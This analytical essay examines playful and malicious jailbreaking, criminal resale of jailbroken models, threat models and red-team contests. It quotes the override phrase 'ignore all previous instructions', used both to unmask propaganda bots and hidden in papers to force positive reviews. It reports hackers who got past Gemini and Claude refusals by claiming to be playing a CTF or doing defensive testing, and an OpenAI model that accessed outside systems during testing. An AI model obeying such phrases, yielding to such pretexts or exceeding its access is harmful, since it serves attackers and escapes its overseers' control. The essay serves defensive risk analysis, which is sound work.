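Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, reports that a Russian-speaking hacker known as Trim built a commercial attack tool on jailbroken Claude models. In February 2025, someone on the crime site BreachForums had already offered a similar tool that ran on Grok, according to The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*.

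These cases prove that criminals resell jailbroken access, but not that they got the jailbreaks from hobbyists. None of the reports traces the source of the text that Kriminal adds to its requests, and a professional such as Trim may not need anyone's help. Copying is still likely, since sellers have little reason to write their own jailbreaks when others share them for free.

Sellers can also offer models that don't need jailbreaking. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) describes Luciferus, a service that the security company Sophos found on a Russian-language crime forum in August 2026. Its seller advertises it as a replacement for jailbroken chatbots. A jailbreak stops working when the provider patches it, while a model without safeguards keeps answering. Sophos suspects, with low confidence, that Luciferus runs on Qwen, a family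 of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. When the researchers asked for a simple program to control someone else's computer remotely, the cheapest version supplied code, which they did not test.

Anyone can get a similar model free of charge. SiliconANGLE cites a ThreatDown count of 6,644 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, with labels such as "uncensored" and "unfiltered". People downloaded them more than 22 million times in 30 days, though one person can download a model many times, and many of those people presumably wanted racy stories. Still, a criminal who can choose among thousands of unrestricted models doesn't have to wait for a hobbyist to jailbreak ChatGPT. But some of these models are probably hobby projects too, so enthusiasts may be supplying criminals by a different route.

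On November 24, 2026, the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that attackers were pairing automated hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). An API lets other software use a model, and a reseller sells that access on to others. Resold access need not involve a jailbreak, since a buyer may only want to hide from the provider. The hacking software is a clearer example of reuse because its makers designed it for red teaming.

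According to the NCSC, these tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities, but they made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. A published jailbreak could therefore do harm by saving criminals time, even if it gave them no information they couldn't find elsewhere.

Some of the market is also fraudulent. *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов* (2026), an article in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti, quotes experts who say that people buying special "hacking" AI on the dark web are overpaying for ordinary, safe models. Kriminal's own figures aren't evidence of widespread crime either. It advertises more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, or about eight messages each, while its cheapest paid plan allows around 200 a month. Either the sellers made up these figures or most users were only trying out the service.

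A published jailbreak adds to harm only if a malicious user tries it while it still works and gains something they couldn't get elsewhere. In routine cybercrime, they often gain nothing extra, because open models are good enough. They are much more likely to gain something when a leading model can do what no open model can, which is also when a jailbreak most impresses other jailbreakers.

### From game cheats to cybercrime

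Another worry is that jailbreakers themselves will move on to crime. The best-known evidence for this comes from games. *Pathways into Cyber Crime* (2017), a report by the UK's National Crime Agency, drew on interviews with young offenders and people on the fringes of crime. Some had started on websites for game cheats and "modding" (altering games), then drifted to criminal hacking forums without thinking much about the consequences. They often cared less about money than about completing a challenge and proving themselves to their peers. The average age of suspects in the agency's cybercrime investigations in 2015 was 17, compared with 37 in its drug cases.

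These motives closely resemble those of playful jailbreakers, and gaming capital helps explain why some people move from cheating in games to hacking. A teenager who has run out of ways to impress people on a cheating forum can find a more demanding audience on a hacking forum, where members also share tools and advice.

But the agency started with people who had already got into trouble and looked back at their histories. Even if that method shows that many offenders once cheated at games, it can't show that many people who cheat at games become offenders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 1,000 young cybercriminals and 2 million teenagers who have cheated at a video game. Even if all 1,000 criminals started by cheating at games, only one in 2,000 of the teenagers who cheated became a criminal.

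The real rate is unknown, but later research also treats the move from gaming to cybercrime as unusual. *From playing games to committing crimes* (2019), by Hughes, Collier and Hutchings, used network analysis and other methods to try to identify members of a gaming forum who were likely to be involved in cybercrime. Trying to single them out makes more sense if they were a minority.

The same interests can also lead to respectable jobs. Morris became a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Alex Albert, who ran Jailbreak Chat as a student, went to work for Anthropic. Both are famous because they did well, so we can learn no more about the typical jailbreaker from them than from the agency's offenders.

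Chatbots may also make it easier for young people to move from cheating in games to crime. Game cheats once had to learn a lot before they could attack a company, and many must have lost interest on the way. In February 2025, Tokyo police arrested three boys aged 14 to 16 on suspicion of breaking into the systems of Rakuten Mobile, a phone company, with a program that ChatGPT had helped them improve. The boys allegedly sold the phone contracts they obtained, so this was not purely for fun, even if it began that way. With AI help, a bored teenager can commit a crime while still treating it as a game.

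Jailbreaking a chatbot is less serious than what many game cheaters do on their way to crime. Someone who knocks an opponent offline to win a match has already attacked another person's connection. A jailbreaker usually stays inside their own account and would have to decide separately to target someone else. We can't tell from research on game cheating how often jailbreakers make that decision, and nobody seems to have followed a group of them long enough to find out.

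### Attackers who say they are playing

If people accept play as an excuse, attackers will claim to be playing. Google's threat intelligence team reported in November 2025 that a hacker it linked to China had asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, for help with an attack and been refused. The hacker then claimed to be playing in a capture-the-flag contest, a game in which people practice breaking into computers, and got the help. Anthropic reported the same month that hackers working for the Chinese state had told Claude they worked for a security firm and were doing defensive tests. Trim's attack tool also used a respectable label, since "pentest" is short for penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to try to break into its systems.

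Players and attackers can both easily say "it's only a game," so a provider learns very little from hearing it, even when it's true. A student who really is entering a capture-the-flag contest will type nearly the same words as a hacker who is lying about entering one.

Some behavior is harder to fake because it means giving up something an attacker wants. One example is seeking only useless output. Willison asked for a list of crimes he had no use for, and competitors in HackAPrompt tried to extract a meaningless sentence. Reporting a working jailbreak to the provider is a better sign of playful intent, because an attacker who reports it will probably lose it. An attacker could still practice on a useless target first, or report an old jailbreak and keep a better one.

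### Pliny the Liberator

Pliny the Liberator, also known as Pliny the Prompter, is probably the most famous jailbreaker and one of the hardest to classify. Four hours after OpenAI introduced GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, Pliny posted a jailbreak on X that anyone could copy. It made ChatGPT write explicit lyrics and try to diagnose patients from X-rays, among other things.

In an interview with VentureBeat (2024), Pliny gave several motives for jailbreaking. One was defiance: "I intensely dislike when I'm told I can't do something." Another was the pleasure of beating a company's researchers despite all their resources. Pliny's favorite jailbreak was of a Claude model, partly because the results were so funny. Pliny's Discord community had started with a few friends who set one another challenges. Pliny also had a political aim, to persuade people that safeguards are mostly futile and that AI would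 be better off without its "chains", and made some money from contract work that included red teaming.

Nothing in the interview suggests that Pliny intended to hurt anybody. Pliny called public jailbreaking a service to AI companies and said, "in a way we're helping do their job for them." The companies had sent warnings but had never banned Pliny. Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, the introduction to a podcast interview, reports that by late 2025 Pliny was helping to lead a group of 28 well-intentioned hackers committed to "radical transparency", and had turned down a jailbreaking challenge from Anthropic.

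Publishing a jailbreak helps a company to the extent that the company can fix it, so the defense is weaker when the person publishing can foresee that a fix won't hold. Pliny told VentureBeat that, as far as Pliny knew, no company had ever fully patched one of these jailbreaks, and that a few retries or changed words usually got them working again. If Pliny was right, companies could do little with the warning, while anyone else could keep using the jailbreak.

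Pliny could reply that the public deserves to know how weak the safeguards are, especially when companies imply otherwise. That is a good reason to publish proof that a jailbreak works, but a screenshot can often prove this without revealing the prompt. Judging by the interview, Pliny is a playful user with a cause who means no harm but knowingly accepts a risk to other people. It is unknown how much harm has followed, since neither account connects a crime to one of Pliny's prompts.

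### Unmasking bots

The phrase "ignore all previous instructions" became a popular joke on social media. People who suspect that an account posting propaganda is a language model reply with the phrase and ask for something silly. In the best-known screenshot, an account with a Russian flag stops arguing about the war in Ukraine and posts a cupcake recipe.

Day, Jezierska and Woodgate (2026), in *Ignore All Previous Instructions*, argue that getting bots to expose themselves is a form of peace building. A crowd of bots can make an extreme opinion seem widely shared. Exposing one shows readers that the anger is partly manufactured, without deleting anything. The researchers call this jailbreaking, but it is at least as close to prompt injection, because the user is trying to override the instructions of whoever set up the bot.

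The motive may be pure mischief. One Reddit title for the cupcake screenshot called the bot an "absolute mad-lad". The user intends to embarrass whoever runs the account, so someone does lose out, but a propagandist deserves little sympathy. This case therefore shows that an adversarial user can want to spoil things for another person without being malicious.

The benefits are less certain. Day and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has verified the screenshot, and they leave the question of whether unmasking works to future research. They warn that a better bot will ignore the trick and may then pass for human. They also say that a wrong guess does little harm, since a real person will just be confused. That seems too optimistic in a heated argument, where a crowd may already want a reason to dismiss someone. A person might also reply with a cupcake recipe as a joke and be mistaken for a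 bot.

The wording of a prompt isn't enough to tell who is using it or why. A joker can use "ignore all previous instructions" to expose a propaganda bot. Day and colleagues mention researchers who hid the same phrase in their academic papers, followed by an order to give only a positive review, in the hope that a reviewer would hand the paper to an AI.

### The one-dollar car

In December 2023, a visitor to a California car dealer's website got its chatbot to agree to sell him a Chevrolet Tahoe, an expensive SUV, for one dollar. He did not get the car, but the exchange became a famous joke after he posted it online.

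This stunt was about as harmless as playful jailbreaking gets. The visitor wanted the chatbot to make an absurd promise and wasn't trying to get the Tahoe. The dealer was somewhat embarrassed and learned that its chatbot would agree to almost anything.

The case changes if the customer demands the car. Someone who coaxes a small shop's chatbot into an enormous discount, places an order and threatens to sue is trying to profit at the shop's expense. The conversation with the chatbot could be identical to the joker's up to the last message, and the customer might not have decided yet whether to treat the discount as a joke or try to claim it. As in brink play, the customer can use the game as an excuse, keeping the discount if the shop honors it and claiming to have been joking if the shop objects.

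Companies may be held to their chatbots' promises. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement discounts. He had asked an honest question and believed the answer. A customer who has spent half an hour tricking a chatbot into making an offer should have a much weaker claim, because he knows the offer isn't serious.

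### Why a conversation rarely reveals the motive

A user might ask a chatbot how a character in a story would get into a neighbor's Wi-Fi. The chatbot declines. The user rewords the request four times, gets an answer, types "finally!" and leaves. This could be a playful user trying to win a bet with a friend, a novelist finishing a chapter, or someone who wants to get into a real neighbor's Wi-Fi. These users differ mostly in what they do next, which the provider can't see.

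Malicious users would be hard to single out even with a good detector, because they are probably a small minority of those who try to get past safeguards. Nobody knows the real figures, but suppose a service has 100 malicious users and 100,000 playful ones. A detector that flags 90% of the malicious users and 5% of the playful ones would flag 90 malicious users and 5,000 playful ones.

| | Users | Flagged | Not flagged |
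|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Playful | 100,000 | 5,000 | 95,000 |

The detector flags 5,090 people, of whom 90 are malicious. Only 1.8% of its flags are correct, even though it catches 90% of malicious users and clears 95% of playful ones, because playful users far outnumber malicious ones. Statisticians call overlooking this imbalance the base-rate fallacy.

The result is less sensitive to the assumed numbers than it might seem. With ten times as many malicious users, still only 15% of the detector's flags would be correct. For half of its flags to be correct in the original example, the detector could flag no more than 90 of the 100,000 playful users (0.09%). It would have to cut its false alarms to about one fifty-fifth of their original number without missing any more malicious users.

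A flag is still useful, because it makes the chance that a user is malicious nearly 18 times as high, up from about one in a thousand. The provider could run a second detector on the flagged users. If it were equally accurate and made its mistakes independently, 81 malicious and 250 playful users would remain, so about a quarter of the remaining flags would be right. In practice, the detectors' mistakes would probably overlap, since a playful user who writes a convincing villain may fool both.

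Seeing more of a user's conversations would help distinguish play from misuse more than getting a second opinion on the same one. Someone who needs instructions to work will often come back if the instructions fail, perhaps with an error message, while a player who has taken a screenshot has little reason to return. But some hobbyists also enjoy making things work, and a careful attacker can take the error message to another chatbot.

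## What playful users change in a threat model

A threat model is a written account of which attackers developers should prepare for before releasing a model, how capable those attackers are likely to be and what they could do with a forbidden answer. Most published threat models for AI focus on people who mean harm and hardly mention playful users, who probably far outnumber them.

### How developers describe an attacker

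A description of an attacker usually covers aim, skill, resources, persistence (how long the attacker will keep trying) and access, which ranges from an ordinary chat window to the files that make up the model. These details determine whether a safeguard is good enough. For example, a filter that takes seven hours to beat will stop somebody who gives up after one hour, but it will barely slow down somebody willing to spend a month.

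The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's draft guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), recommend that before training a model, developers identify who might misuse it, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, the tasks the model could help with, and the harm itself. Developers should then estimate the risk, taking into account how many malicious people there may be and what they could already do with other tools.

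*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical "novice" attacker who works alone, has little or no experience in the relevant field and has less than $30,000. It counts an effort as a misuse attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

A threat model can treat a safeguard as a delay. Suppose an attacker needs *r* answers and can use *Q* of them a day. The work takes *r*/*Q* days without safeguards and *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days with them, where *E*(*r*) is the time spent getting past the safeguards. An attacker who needs 60 answers and can use three a day would finish in 20 days. If each answer also takes half a day of jailbreaking, the project grows to 50 days, and an attacker willing to spend only a month will fail. But if someone else has already published a jailbreak that works every time, the attacker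 can use it and finish in 20 days.

Companies describe similar people. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic expects that non-experts trying to make a biological weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. An earlier version of its scaling policy described attackers with an undergraduate-level science background. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to estimate how likely severe harm is with its safeguards in place. OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

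Developers can also misjudge access. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biology filters did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms, and none of them would have needed a jailbreak to get past the filters. Many of the firms that vetted them could not have screened out the attackers Anthropic was worried about.

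### Where hobbyists come in

In its draft, NIST gives ordinary users only the job of reporting misuse and flaws. It advises developers to consider what information about getting around safeguards may become public, but doesn't discuss who would publish it. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers seven kinds of misuse, from fraud to biological weapons, none of which is hobbyist jailbreaking.

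Hobbyists may still be essential to the attack that worries Anthropic most. In the scenario the company considers most likely in biology, a malicious person uses a highly effective universal jailbreak that someone else has already found and published. Clymer and colleagues say that people who aren't misusers themselves may find and share jailbreaks that greatly increase the risk from novices.

Hobbyists belong in a threat model as a source of jailbreak methods, even if they never use those methods to hurt anybody. The number of people looking for jailbreaks, and their reasons for looking, affect how soon one becomes public. That matters even if a developer cares only about whether a jailbreak is public, not who published it. It still makes sense to leave hobbyists off a list of attackers, since they don't want to build a weapon.

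Most of what playful users find is probably of little use to a serious attacker, because a trick that produces one startling paragraph won't get somebody through months of laboratory work. Anthropic states in *Activating ASL-3 protections* that the safeguards it introduced in 2025 against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons aren't meant to stop jailbreaks that aren't universal. In its risk report, the company is also less concerned about methods that work only briefly or make the model's answers worse.

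Playful users differ from the novice attacker in almost every respect except access:

| | Novice attacker in biology | Playful users |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Large-scale harm | Interest, fun or an audience |
| Skill | Basic technical background | Mostly ordinary, with a few experts at jailbreaking |
| Resources | Less than $30,000 | A free account or a subscription |
| Persistence | Weeks or months | Often minutes or hours |
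| Access | An ordinary account | An ordinary account |
| Number | Very few | Very many |
| After a success | Uses the method | Often shares it and looks for something new |

The entries for playful users are rough because nobody has measured how long they typically spend or how often they share. In the UK survey, about half of those who had tried to get past a refusal had tried only once. Players have little at stake and can stop whenever they get bored.

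Playful users like novelty, so many of them will probably try to jailbreak a new model in the days after its release. A provider that plans for a low, steady rate of attempts could therefore be unprepared for this early surge, which would come when it knows least about how its safeguards perform in public.

### What numbers alone can do

Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 100,000 would find a way past a particular safeguard. A small test could miss a method that the public later finds.

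Each person has a 99.999% chance of missing it. If *n* people search independently and each has probability *p* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| People searching | Chance that at least one finds it |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% |

A team of 100 would almost certainly miss the flaw. Among a million users, ten would find it on average, and at least one almost certainly would.

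*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to requests instead of people. A developer may test a model on a few thousand requests before releasing it to users who send billions. To predict rare failures, the researchers measured how likely each test request was to produce a harmful answer, even if it hadn't produced one yet, and then extrapolated from the riskiest requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

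This method assumes that the public will send the same kinds of requests as the testers. Playful users may not, because many of them enjoy trying something that nobody has thought of.

Users can also succeed by repeating the same request. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 answers to each request from open-weight models, without changing the request. An AI judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. A simpler keyword test counted at least one success for every request. Even by the stricter measure, one refusal is weak evidence that a model will refuse the same request again.

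The calculation with a million users exaggerates the chance of a discovery in some ways. Many people paste in the same jailbreak from Reddit, so their attempts aren't independent. Most users also never try to jailbreak a chatbot. Roughly a quarter of weekly users in the UK survey had tried. If the same share of the million tried, each with the same one-in-100,000 chance, the chance of a discovery would fall to 92%.

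Professional testers are also much better at finding flaws than the average user. To match the million users, each of the 100 testers would need a 9.5% chance of finding the flaw, about 9,500 times the chance I gave an ordinary user. That may be realistic for a flaw that experts know how to look for. A crowd has a bigger advantage when a discovery depends on an unusual hobby, a rare dialect or luck.

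### How complicated real jailbreaks are

Having many casual users would matter less if jailbreaks were too elaborate for them to write. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, looked for signs that jailbreaks are this elaborate in 2.2 million conversations. Most came from ordinary chatbot use, and some from hacker events or a site where people shared their wildest chats.

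The researchers measured features of a sample of about 104,000 conversations, such as length, variety of vocabulary, readability and how far the text could be compressed. They compared apparent jailbreaks with ordinary chats using Cliff's delta, which is based on every possible pair of one conversation from each group. Delta is the share of pairs in which the first group's conversation scores higher, minus the share in which it scores lower. A delta of 0 means that neither group tends to score higher, and 1 or −1 means that the groups don't overlap.

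The mean delta across 36 comparisons was 0.016. Ignoring ties, this is equivalent to one group scoring higher in 50.8% of pairs and lower in 49.2%. Only three of the 36 comparisons showed even a small effect, so the mean isn't hiding large positive and negative differences that cancel out. The largest effect was for length, with successful jailbreaks longer than ordinary chats in about 60% of pairs.

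The study's main weakness is how it identifies jailbreaks. The researchers used software to score each conversation for toxicity. They counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if the user's words scored above 0.5 out of 1, and as a successful attempt if the chatbot's words did too. By this standard, about 5% of the conversations were jailbreak attempts.

Somebody who swears at a chatbot over a broken spreadsheet could therefore count as a jailbreaker, while somebody who politely talks it into explaining how to make a weapon might not. The researchers used toxicity because intent is hard to measure in chat logs, but toxicity is a poor substitute. Any polite jailbreaks ended up among the ordinary chats, which could have made the two groups look more alike than they are.

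A simple text can also be hard to discover. Someone might spend a week finding a sentence that works, which others can then copy in a second. The results therefore don't rule out that few people can invent a good jailbreak, even if almost anyone can use one. Creo and colleagues call the current situation "a fragile equilibrium", partly because experts could publish something more sophisticated for laypeople to copy.

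The conversations date from 2023 and 2024, before today's models and safeguards. In the one collection that allowed a comparison over time, the chatbot's replies became less toxic in June 2023, while users' behavior hardly changed. There seems to be no newer public study that counts jailbreak attempts in chat logs. Few people outside AI companies have the data for one.

### Where jailbreaks turn up

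For *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) used software to search online communities for jailbreaks and similar attacks between January and May 2025. After removing duplicates, they had 198 attacks: 85 from Discord (43%), 62 from Reddit (31%), 36 from the code-sharing site GitHub (18%) and 15 from security forums (8%).

The researchers describe Discord as the place where communities invent jailbreaks before passing them on to slower platforms. That is plausible, because people on Discord can test ideas together in real time. But the study was a single snapshot of where the software found each method, which may not be where the method began. It also covered only public, English-language communities.

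Most of the methods were not very dangerous. The researchers rated them out of 100 for potential harm, sophistication and popularity, and none scored above 47. They also tried each method in 71 variations on nine commercial models, and only 2% of the attempts produced harmful content. The researchers suspect that people keep the most powerful methods private. Hobbyists who want credit have a reason to publish theirs, so public forums may represent playful users better than they represent criminals.

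Popular jailbreaks may also change slowly enough for defenders to keep up. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) simulated their spread during 2023, partly from votes on Alex Albert's website Jailbreak Chat. A detector trained on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. A detector retrained every week on its own past decisions missed 0.3% overall. However, votes are an imperfect measure of use, and this retraining worked less well on completely new kinds of jailbreak.

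### The days before a patch

The harm from a public jailbreak depends heavily on how many malicious users see it before the provider fixes it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 malicious users could benefit from a new jailbreak, and that each day 2% of those who haven't seen it come across it.

| Time until the patch | Malicious users who have seen it | Those who have had it for at least two weeks |
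|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 6 | 0 |
| 30 days | 45 | 28 |
| 90 days | 84 | 78 |

The middle column matters when a single answer is enough to do harm, and the last column matters when an attacker needs prolonged help. In this example, a patch after three days prevents all the harm that requires prolonged help, but it comes too late to stop six people who needed only one answer.

Publicity can matter as much as speed. If the jailbreak becomes news and 10% of the remaining malicious users find it each day, 27 of them rather than six will have found it after three days. If the finder reports it privately, none of them will learn about it from that person.

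Clymer and colleagues ran a more detailed simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly made all the safeguards useless. The risk took three months to exceed the acceptable level because attackers needed time to complete their projects. A developer that could respond within a month would therefore have been fast enough. The researchers acknowledge that a month would be too slow if attackers could cause large-scale harm within days. They also assume that publishing a jailbreak doesn't lead more people to attempt an attack, which may be wrong if the jailbreak gets a lot of attention.

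A patch doesn't always end the problem either. Criminals can resell jailbroken access to people who have never seen the jailbreak. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* also notes that attackers may use several companies' models for different parts of an operation, so fixing one model may only send them to another.

Anthropic takes publicity into account when it decides how to respond to a jailbreak. It also considers how well the jailbreak works, how much a fix would cost and how the fix would affect legitimate users. It pays outside firms to look for public jailbreaks and black markets, including on the dark web.

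### When scattered play adds up

A threat model can mostly ignore rude limericks that stay on people's own screens, even if a million people ask for one.

Fake sexual images of real people are different because every image has a victim, so the harm grows with the number of users even if none of them shares a method. NIST lists these images among the harms that AI misuse already causes. Someone can make one of a colleague as a joke without much skill or persistence, and a fast patch can't undo the harm already done.

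Harms that require many steps depend much more on whether somebody publishes a reliable method. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) illustrates this with a simple model based on the most successful tester of an Anthropic safeguard. In the model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets only partial information. If a project needed a detailed answer at each of ten steps, the attacker's chance of getting all ten would be 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%.

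This is only a rough guide, because real attackers can ask again and some steps are harder than others. But a jailbreak that worked 99% of the time would raise the chance from 0.6% to about 90%, so for this kind of harm, one reliable public method can matter more than many isolated successes.

### When the system can act

An AI agent can supply some of the skill and persistence that an attacker lacks. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that the scores of OpenAI's models on a capture-the-flag exercise rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. According to the article, such progress could greatly increase the number of people able to carry out cyberattacks. Those models are now old, and their successors can work for much longer without help.

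A threat model based on how long a person will keep trying becomes less useful when the person can hand the work to an agent. A playful user might spend five minutes on a prompt that sets an agent working for hours. Agents may also be easier to misuse. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) summarizes research that found agents built on older language models significantly more vulnerable to jailbreaks than the models themselves.

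An agent's output can be an action, so a patch may also come too late to prevent harm. Someone who asks an agent to break into a website, just to see whether it will, may find out only after it has done so. If the agent deleted a database in the process, the provider can't restore it by patching the jailbreak that afternoon.

This can happen even when everyone thinks they are running a test. In August 2026, eWeek reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed outside systems during the company's cybersecurity testing. OpenAI then tightened the model's network access and permissions. These restrictions limit what an agent can do regardless of the user's motive.

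## How well red teams and contests represent real users and attackers

Developers can't ask criminals to test their safeguards, so they ask other people and hope the results also apply to real attackers. A group of testers that suits one question can mislead about another. A hundred office workers who try a chatbot for an afternoon can show how often ordinary people would get past its refusals, but a safeguard that stopped all of them could still fail against one patient expert. A hundred contest champions would better show what an expert can find, but they might also get past safeguards that stop nearly everyone else.

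### The contests of 2026

*AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes the Arena, a website where people compete for money by getting AI models to break their rules. In October 2026 Gray Swan, which runs the Arena, offered $300,000 for attacks on AI agents in its largest contest so far. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI provided the prize money. Entrants used prompt injection, hiding their instructions in material that an agent would read.

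When the Arena opened in September 2024, contestants could break some open models from Chinese companies within minutes, and they usually broke even the best-defended models within about a day. The top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking agents takes more technical skill, and Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. About 15,000 people have joined the Arena's Discord community, but Fredrikson said the number would be falling if the company hadn't worked to keep them interested. He still thinks an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become fairly competent without years of practice. Even so, the contests probably now represent amateurs less well than they did, and specialists better.

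Another security company, CrowdStrike, also ran a $100,000 challenge on attacking agents, *Agents of Chaos*, from August 31 to September 29, 2026. An earlier CrowdStrike game introduced thousands of players to prompt injection.

*APort Vault* (2026) describes a smaller contest in which entrants used a web page to talk to an AI agent that made payments for a bank. They tried to make it send money to someone it wasn't allowed to pay. A separate layer authorized payments, so fooling the model wasn't enough. The contest stayed open from March to August, but 98% of the 4,371 attacks arrived in the first week. Nobody won the $5,000 prize for the hardest level.

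Entrants attacked that level 853 times, and every attack failed. If each attack had the same independent chance of working, that chance could still be as high as one in 284, by a standard rule of thumb. At those odds, someone who made 1,000 attacks would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. An unclaimed prize is therefore good evidence that a casual attacker would fail, but much weaker evidence that someone who keeps going for months would fail too.

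### Earlier contests and games

HackAPrompt set the pattern for large contests in 2023. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes its ten challenges, each of which asked entrants to divert a small application, such as a translator, from its task. Entrants solved nine of the ten within a few days, although the organizers had believed the challenges were robust. Nobody solved the tenth, which accepted only emojis.

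*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) describes a contest in which some teams wrote defenses to protect a secret and others tried to extract it. The following spring, Gray Swan (2025) ran a month-long contest with AISI in which entrants tried to make agents do things like reveal private data. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analyze a later Gray Swan contest with a stricter goal, which was to make the agent do something harmful without giving its user any sign that anything was wrong.

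| Contest | Size | Prizes | Main result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt, 2023 | More than 2,800 people and 600,000 prompts | $37,500 | Entrants solved nine of ten challenges | Schulhoff and colleagues |
| SaTML, 2024 | 163 registered teams and 137,063 chats | Cash and travel grants | 35 teams broke at least one defense | *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* |
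| AISI and Gray Swan, 2025 | 1.8 million attempts on 22 models | $171,800 | About 62,000 successes | Gray Swan |
| Hidden attacks on agents, analyzed in 2026 | 464 people and about 272,000 attempts | $40,000 | 8,648 successes, with at least one against each of 13 models | Dziemian and colleagues |
| Payment agent, 2026 | 1,128 sessions and 4,371 attacks | $6,500 | Nobody beat the hardest level | *APort Vault* |

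Success rates from different contests are not directly comparable because the contests count different things. In HackAPrompt, 7.7% of the prompts that people tried in the practice area worked, compared with 83.2% of the prompts they submitted for scoring. The second rate is almost eleven times as high for the same models because people mostly submitted prompts they had already seen succeed.

Other projects are primarily games. In Gandalf, made by the security company Lakera, the player tries to talk a model into revealing a password, over eight levels of increasing difficulty. In Tensor Trust, each player has an imaginary bank account and writes instructions to a model to protect it, while trying to break into other players' accounts. Its creators have released more than 126,000 attacks by players.

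In *Hacc-Man*, Valentim, Falk and Inie (2024) describe an arcade cabinet they built, with a joystick and a choice of six opponents. One is a car dealer's chatbot that the player must persuade to give away a car. Another tells stories to children, and the player has to make it swear. A help button reveals the opponent's hidden instructions. The researchers wanted to teach people about the weaknesses of language models, make them more confident using the models, and study how they solve creative problems. They don't yet report results from players, but the game collects each player's age, gender and experience with language models, which could eventually show how different kinds of people play.

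At DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, more than 2,000 people attacked language models in August 2023, in sessions of less than an hour. In February 2025, Anthropic put a version of Claude with new classifiers online for about a week and challenged the public to get answers to eight levels of questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants sent more than 300,000 messages. Four of them passed every level, one with a universal jailbreak. The two events sampled very different attackers, because DEF CON visitors had less than an hour per session, while participants in Anthropic's challenge could spend about a week on the same classifiers.

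### Who enters

Contests draw only people who choose to enter, and most of the attempts come from the keenest of them. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analyzed, the 50 most active entrants made about 88% of the attempts, or nearly 4,800 each, compared with about 80 each for the other 414. The overall success rate therefore describes those 50 much better than the other entrants, and it may not describe the public at all.

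Contest players also vary widely in skill. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025) studied a ten-day contest that HackerOne ran with Hack The Box, a hacking training site, in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 took part. About 98% of the active players solved the first task, but only 34% solved the last. According to HackerOne's *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF*, roughly a third of the players solved everything and many solved very little, so very few performed near the average.

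Organizers can influence who turns up. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the people in the AISI contest as "expert red teamers". But Gray Swan set aside $5,000 for beginners, with $100 for each of the first 50 newcomers to break a model. It also promised fast-tracked job interviews to the ten people with the most successes. Gray Swan's *Proving Ground*, a series of weekly challenges, also advertises a route to paid security work. These incentives bring in ambitious people, who have a reason to keep going after they stop having fun.

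Relying on volunteers like these makes ordinary users look more dangerous than they are. It can also make serious attackers look less dangerous, because they are unlikely to volunteer. They probably avoided Inie and colleagues' interviews, for example.

Some entrants may not do the work themselves. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) describes RitzSec, a general hacking contest that allowed limited help from AI but didn't let AI solve a challenge by itself. After it closed, the organizers banned about a hundred teams. If the same thing happens in jailbreaking contests, the results will show what people can do with good AI tools. That may be a realistic picture of attackers in late 2026, but it is a less useful measure of how ingenious people are without AI.

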